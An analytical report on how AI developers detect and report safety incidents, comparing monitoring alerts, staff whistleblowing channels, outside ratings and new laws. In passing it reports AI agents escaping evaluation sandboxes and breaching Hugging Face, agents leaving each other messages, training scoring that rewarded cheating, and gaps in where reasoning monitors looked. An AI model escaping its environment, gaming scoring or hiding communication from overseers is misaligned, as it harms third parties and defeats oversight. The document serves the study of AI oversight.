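By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's teams were producing new training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than its systems could check them. During a month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

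Reporter concentration loses its usual meaning when one monitoring system may file nearly every report. It is more useful to compare where alerts come from with where agents work. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads, where the July incident began. Anthropic had also expanded its monitoring of coding agents, and says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. At both companies, an absence of alerts from evaluations would have been weak evidence of how agents behaved there. Before treating a quiet area as safe, an analyst would need to know how many agent runs took place in each area and what share of them the software reviewed.

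The share of reports made anonymously is meaningful only for reports from people. If a developer counts automatic alerts together with staff reports, that share falls even though employees are behaving the same way. The same thing happens when a company hotline starts to log conversations with managers. Alerts and staff reports therefore need separate counts.

Continuous software monitoring nearly eliminates reporting delay, leaving the time people take to respond to an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained control of machines well outside their test environment.

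OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitors flag something worrying. If the teams on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. If that rule had applied to the 19 July alert, a pause would have been due at about 13:00. Hugging Face, whose breach began on a Saturday, has also changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

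Response times are useful only if the developer also records what the responders decided. OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the run continue, so the alert could have appeared as a success in a chart of response times.

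## Staff reporting channels at AI developers

In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages, about six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff also see things that monitoring doesn't cover, such as a colleague skipping a test. Outsiders need figures on staff reports to know whether staff pass on what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish none, whether totals, severity classes, sources or reporting times. They have described some of their reporting rules, which would affect any such figures.

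### What staff can use

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour anonymous hotline, in April 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy that October, after a damaging public row over the terms it imposed on departing staff. The current version, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's safety policies. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm, including gaps in testing and weak safeguards.

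At OpenAI, people who report misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days, but the company sets neither deadline for safety concerns. Its compliance team reviews those concerns with subject experts and tells the reporter when the review is over. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation, because the aim is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee.

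OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", and offers the hotline to people who are uncomfortable with that or think an issue needs more attention. This is sensible because a colleague who knows the system can often settle the matter quickly. But the hotline will then mostly receive concerns that someone has already raised without success, and these will tend to be older and more serious than average. A high share of severe reports and long delays, two of the signs of suppression, could therefore come from the policy itself, even if everyone at OpenAI speaks freely.

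OpenAI asks contractors to report first to their own employer, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. Their reports may stay in that employer's files, as many contractors' injury reports did on the British railways.

Anthropic lists three channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns to better protect insiders, notes that the published policy covers only the anonymous line. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. The anonymous line runs on software from NAVEX, a hotline company, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy. In the October 2024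 version of that policy, Anthropic said this officer would update the board on substantial cases and overall trends, so the company should already have figures on reports over time.

The other three developers have published less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public whistleblowing policy at Google, Meta or xAI, although Google and Meta had public codes of conduct that banned retaliation. Google told the institute that staff could report anonymously with technical protection for their identity. xAI said staff could report anonymously to a manager, the personnel department, the company's lawyers or a public authority, but it described no technical protection and had no deadlines.

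Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was writing a new procedure for AI risks. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will end up with an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer also runs Meta's AI development, so staff who doubt one of that officer's decisions would be reporting to the person who made it.

| Developer | Public policy for staff reports | Anonymous reports | Who receives safety reports | Published figures |
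|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with replies to the reporter | Compliance team, then leaders or the board if needed | None |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Yes, through NAVEX | Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes, by its own account | Several contacts named in the code | None |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Yes, in the planned procedure | Governance body and two senior AI executives, in the planned procedure | None |
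| xAI | None | Yes, with no technical protection described | Manager, personnel department or lawyers | None |

### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the policies in the most detail. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 where it had no information. Some of the items are directly relevant to whether anyone could measure suppression.

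| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting with two-way messages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Regular measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
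| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Several of these scores are doubtful. OpenAI got 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although its policy describes it. It got 10 for both deadlines, although they apply to misconduct, not safety concerns. Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, but in its late 2025 survey answers it appears to promise an acknowledgement within seven days and an outcome within 90. Either Google's answer changed or the graders did not credit it, and outsiders cannot check which because the policy is private.

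The institute also depends on voluntary answers, much as a safety department does. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five not to answer the survey. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their practices may also have changed, but xAI's score of 1.0 for its staff policy is based partly on its not answering the survey and partly on its answers from the previous year.

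The index's row on regular measures matters most here. It covers the number of reports and their outcomes, how long investigations take, the share of anonymous reports, and cases of retaliation. All nine companies in the index, including the Chinese and European ones, scored 0, though a company could still be measuring these things privately. The institute contrasts them with Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, which publish whistleblowing statistics every year. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post, drew the same contrast, and little has changed since.

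Policies also don't show what happens to people who use them. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees of AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. It also warns that an internal policy usually gives staff no legally enforceable rights, and cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report anything report it internally first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier.

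Most evidence on reporting culture comes from individual disputes. An arbitrator has barred a former Meta director from promoting her memoir about the company, under a non-disparagement agreement that carries fines of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute knew of no public retaliation case at Anthropic. A company may have few known cases because it treats reporters well, or because few people there have dared to report.

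### Minor breaches that Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not fully followed the first version in what it called a small number of cases. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes the passage. The lapses concerned the timing of evaluations, the methods used and the safety margin before a danger threshold. In one case, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days late. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and changed the policy in response.

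Anthropic has disclosed minor breaches, including a test finished three days late. Such a breach belongs at the very bottom of the accident pyramid, and developers rarely disclose anything that small. The disclosure shows that at least one developer defines minor breaches and can find and record them. But Anthropic found these by reviewing its own compliance, gave no exact number, and did not say whether any employee had reported them, so the disclosure provides very little evidence of whether staff were willing to report them.

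Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a larger lapse. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives its size, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed. A harm scale like the one used in English hospitals would class this as "no harm" unless somebody had misused the model, while a scale based on how many conversations went unprotected would class it as severe. Readers can't interpret the share of a developer's reports that are severe unless the developer states which kind of scale it uses.

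In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the disclosures as mildly good news. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected Anthropic to admit them all. He says this view presumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst ones.

### What the law will make visible

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of the new laws to give staff of AI developers a reporting channel. It covers companies that train the largest models, and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous channel. The company must give each person who uses the channel a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

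The channel is only for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. This definition fits a safety evaluator well, but perhaps not an engineer who finds a strange file while fixing a server, and it probably excludes contractors. The report must also concern either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

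Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

- interference with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
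- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

On a plain reading, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 does not fit the first three, since it injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether it fits the last. The law therefore requires developers to report only the most severe incidents, and most of those they disclosed in the summer of 2026 may never enter the state's count.

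From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregate summary of the incidents each year, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both counts will come from a handful of companies, so a fall from four incidents one year to two the next could easily be due to chance. An aggregate figure also will not show whether one developer has stopped reporting. The state will know more than it publishes, because its form asks for the date of the event and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also use the form, which gives the state a small check on the developers.

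New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish yearly reports. The Future of Life Institute's list of laws on staff disclosures includes California's SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 but not the New York act, which mainly concerns incident reporting. According to the institute's summary, the Illinois text matches California's on retaliation, the anonymous channel and monthly updates.

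The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two to 15 days to report, depending on the kind of harm, after they learn that their model was involved. As an example of a healthy risk culture, the code suggests publishing the whistleblower policy and telling workers about it every year. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

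| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | When the developer learns its model was involved | 2 to 15 days |

All of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If an agent broke into a system in January and the developer found out in August, a report to California by late August would still be on time. These deadlines also give a company a reason to record a later discovery date than the true one.

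### Severity and concentration

No developer publishes the data needed to test the four signatures on staff reports, so we have to infer from the policies and laws what each would probably look like.

The severity signature depends on minor reports. OpenAI's policy contains no severity classes, and the laws define only the most serious events. Most minor concerns at a developer probably end in a chat message or a meeting. If the formal channel never received them, suppression cannot remove them, and the severe share will be high from the start and stay high. Conversely, if a developer told staff to log every odd piece of agent behaviour, its severe share would collapse within months, with no change in safety or in honesty about serious events.

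Safety staff will file most of the reports, and in California's statutory channel they will by definition file nearly all of them. Their share of reports should be compared with their share of the work of testing and supervising agents, not with their share of headcount. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, 300 of them in safety teams, and receives 12 safety reports a year, eight from those teams. Safety staff are then 6% of the company and file 67% of the reports. If they also do 60% of the testing and supervision, 67% is close to the share we should expect.

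A year with no reports from a group is easier to interpret than a change in its share of reports. In this example, other staff normally file four reports a year. If reports arrive independently, other staff would file none in about 2% of years by chance. A group that normally files one report a year would file none in about 37% of years, so a year without reports from it is almost no evidence of suppression. Looking for reports concentrated among safety staff would miss suppression within that group, since its share would fall and the reports would look more evenly spread.

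### Anonymity and delay

A hotline that hides a caller's name and phone number offers little protection to a member of a small team. Suppose a report describes an evaluation result that only the six people who ran the evaluation had seen. Anyone who knows the project can narrow the reporter down to those six, and perhaps to one by recalling who objected in the meeting. OpenAI promises that it cannot use technical data from its hotline to identify a reporter, but the promise does not cover the content of the report. It also warns that it may not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. On a small team, the details that make a report specific enough to investigate can also identify the person who made it.

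A low anonymous share among safety reports could mean that staff trust the company, or that they see no point in hiding a name anyone could guess. The people with the most to fear may stay silent, go to a regulator, or ask a colleague on another team to file the report, in which case the figures on concentration would count it under the wrong team. The anonymous share across all reports is even less informative, because a company's hotline will mostly carry reports about pay, harassment and expenses, which any of hundreds of people could have filed.

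Late discovery distorts delay more than any other signature. If an engineer finds a problem in a January log in August and reports it the same afternoon, a form that records only the date of the incident will show a delay of seven months. Measuring from the date that staff noticed the problem would avoid this, but at OpenAI that measure would still include any weeks they spent raising it through normal channels, as the policy encourages them to do.

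Late discovery also depends on keeping old logs. One developer told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it logs all internal use of its models and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. Anthropic's oldest known case came to light after about seven months. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have found it, and its figures would show shorter delays and fewer incidents.

### How few reports there would be

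At NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees for 2025, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 83 reports a year on every subject from payroll to harassment. Random variation alone would put most years between 65 and 101. If the company received 83 reports one year, the next year's total would have to fall to about 59 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so no one could tell from the total alone whether a drop of a quarter reflected a real change or chance.

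Safety reports would be far rarer. Product quality and safety makes up a median of 0.69% of reports in NAVEX's data, which would mean 0.57 safety reports a year for this developer, or one every 21 months. Even with normal reporting, 57% of years would have no safety report. If fear halved the probability of reporting, 75% would have none, so a year without a safety report is only weak evidence of suppression.

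The 0.69% figure may be too low for an AI developer, because many of NAVEX's customers are employers for whom product safety is a minor concern. Suppose instead that the developer receives 12 safety reports a year, about 20 times what the median implies, and that 5% of reports are normally severe. The next table compares a normal year with one in which the number of minor reports has fallen enough to double the severe share.

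| Severe reports among 12 | Chance if 5% are normally severe | Chance if the share has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 28% |
| One | 34% | 38% |
| Two or more | 12% | 34% |

Two severe reports out of 12 is 17%, more than three times the normal share, and a share at least this high occurs by chance about 12% of the time. If five developers each watched for it, there would be a 47% chance that at least one raised a false alarm in any given year. The result is still some evidence of suppression, because it is nearly three times as likely when the severe share has doubled. A director who had thought there was a 20% chance of suppression should raise that to about 42%, which is enough to justify asking questions but not accusing anyone.

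Directors who look at quarterly figures, as California's law provides for the anonymous channel, will find changes in severity even harder to detect. If 5% of reports are severe, a quarter with three reports has a 14% chance of including a severe one, which would raise the severe share from zero to a third or more. An analyst would need about 185 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, and collecting them would take 15 years at 12 reports a year. Five developers who pooled their reports could do it in about three years, but only if they used the same severity classes.

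Small numbers of reports also give imprecise estimates of delay. With 12 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the median delay runs from about the third-shortest delay to the third-longest. If those were two days and 60 days, the true median could be anywhere in between.

Developers can collect more reports of minor incidents by logging near misses and small breaches, including late evaluations like the one Anthropic disclosed. Such a log could gather hundreds of entries a year, enough for the share of severe reports to be meaningful.

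### Fields and outside checks

Most of the data needed to check the signatures is easy to record when someone files a report and impossible to reconstruct later. English hospitals left the field for the reporter's profession optional, and it was blank in 84% of reports.

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event, of when a person first noticed it, of the report, and of when it reached someone able to act | Separating late discovery from hesitation and slow handling |
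| First severity grade, final grade, and who changed it and why | Finding reclassification |
| How the event came to light: staff, software, an outsider or an audit | Keeping automatic alerts out of the staff figures |
| Channel used, and whether the reporter gave a name | Comparing anonymous reports within one channel |
| Reporter's broad role, and whether employee or contractor | Measuring concentration |
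| Agent runs or hours of testing in each area that month | Giving concentration a baseline |
| A common number for all reports of the same event | Avoiding double counting |
| Version of the definitions in force | Spotting breaks in the series |
| What the company did, and when it told the reporter | Showing whether reports lead to anything |

The role field has to be broad so that it doesn't identify reporters. "Research", for example, is safer than the name of a six-person team. A developer could have an outside party hold the detailed roles and publish figures only for groups above a certain size. Anonymous reporters should be free to leave the field blank, and the developer should publish how many do, since a growing number of blanks is a sign that reporters are becoming more cautious.

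Even complete fields describe only the events that somebody reported. The best outside check for a developer is to match staff reports with alerts from its monitoring software. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 events that the software flagged, and staff had independently reported ten of them. The reporting probability for that kind of event is about a third, with a 95% interval of 17% to 53%. If staff also reported ten events that the software missed, there were at least 40 events in all. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 10 = 60 if staff and software detect events independently. They probably don't, since both will catch the most blatant cases, so the true number is likely to be above 60.

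An outside evaluator should draw some of the events for this comparison from a random sample of raw logs, because the software's alerts miss whatever it was not built to detect. A yearly anonymous survey can cover problems that leave no log by asking staff whether they saw a safety problem in the past year and what they did about the last one. Regulators can compare the number of staff who go to California's Attorney General with the number who use the internal channel, but the American hotline research found no link between the two, so a low number of reports to the Attorney General offers little reassurance.

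A developer can also test its staff's reporting directly. It could warn everyone that drills will happen, plant 20 harmless but reportable events in its evaluation logs and shared tools over a year, and count the reports. If staff report 12, the chance that they report an event of that kind is around 60%, with a wide interval of 36% to 81%. Staff may also be more willing to report a suspected drill than an event that would embarrass their manager. If the developer repeated the drill every year with the same kinds of event, it would see a large fall in reporting even in a year with no real incidents.
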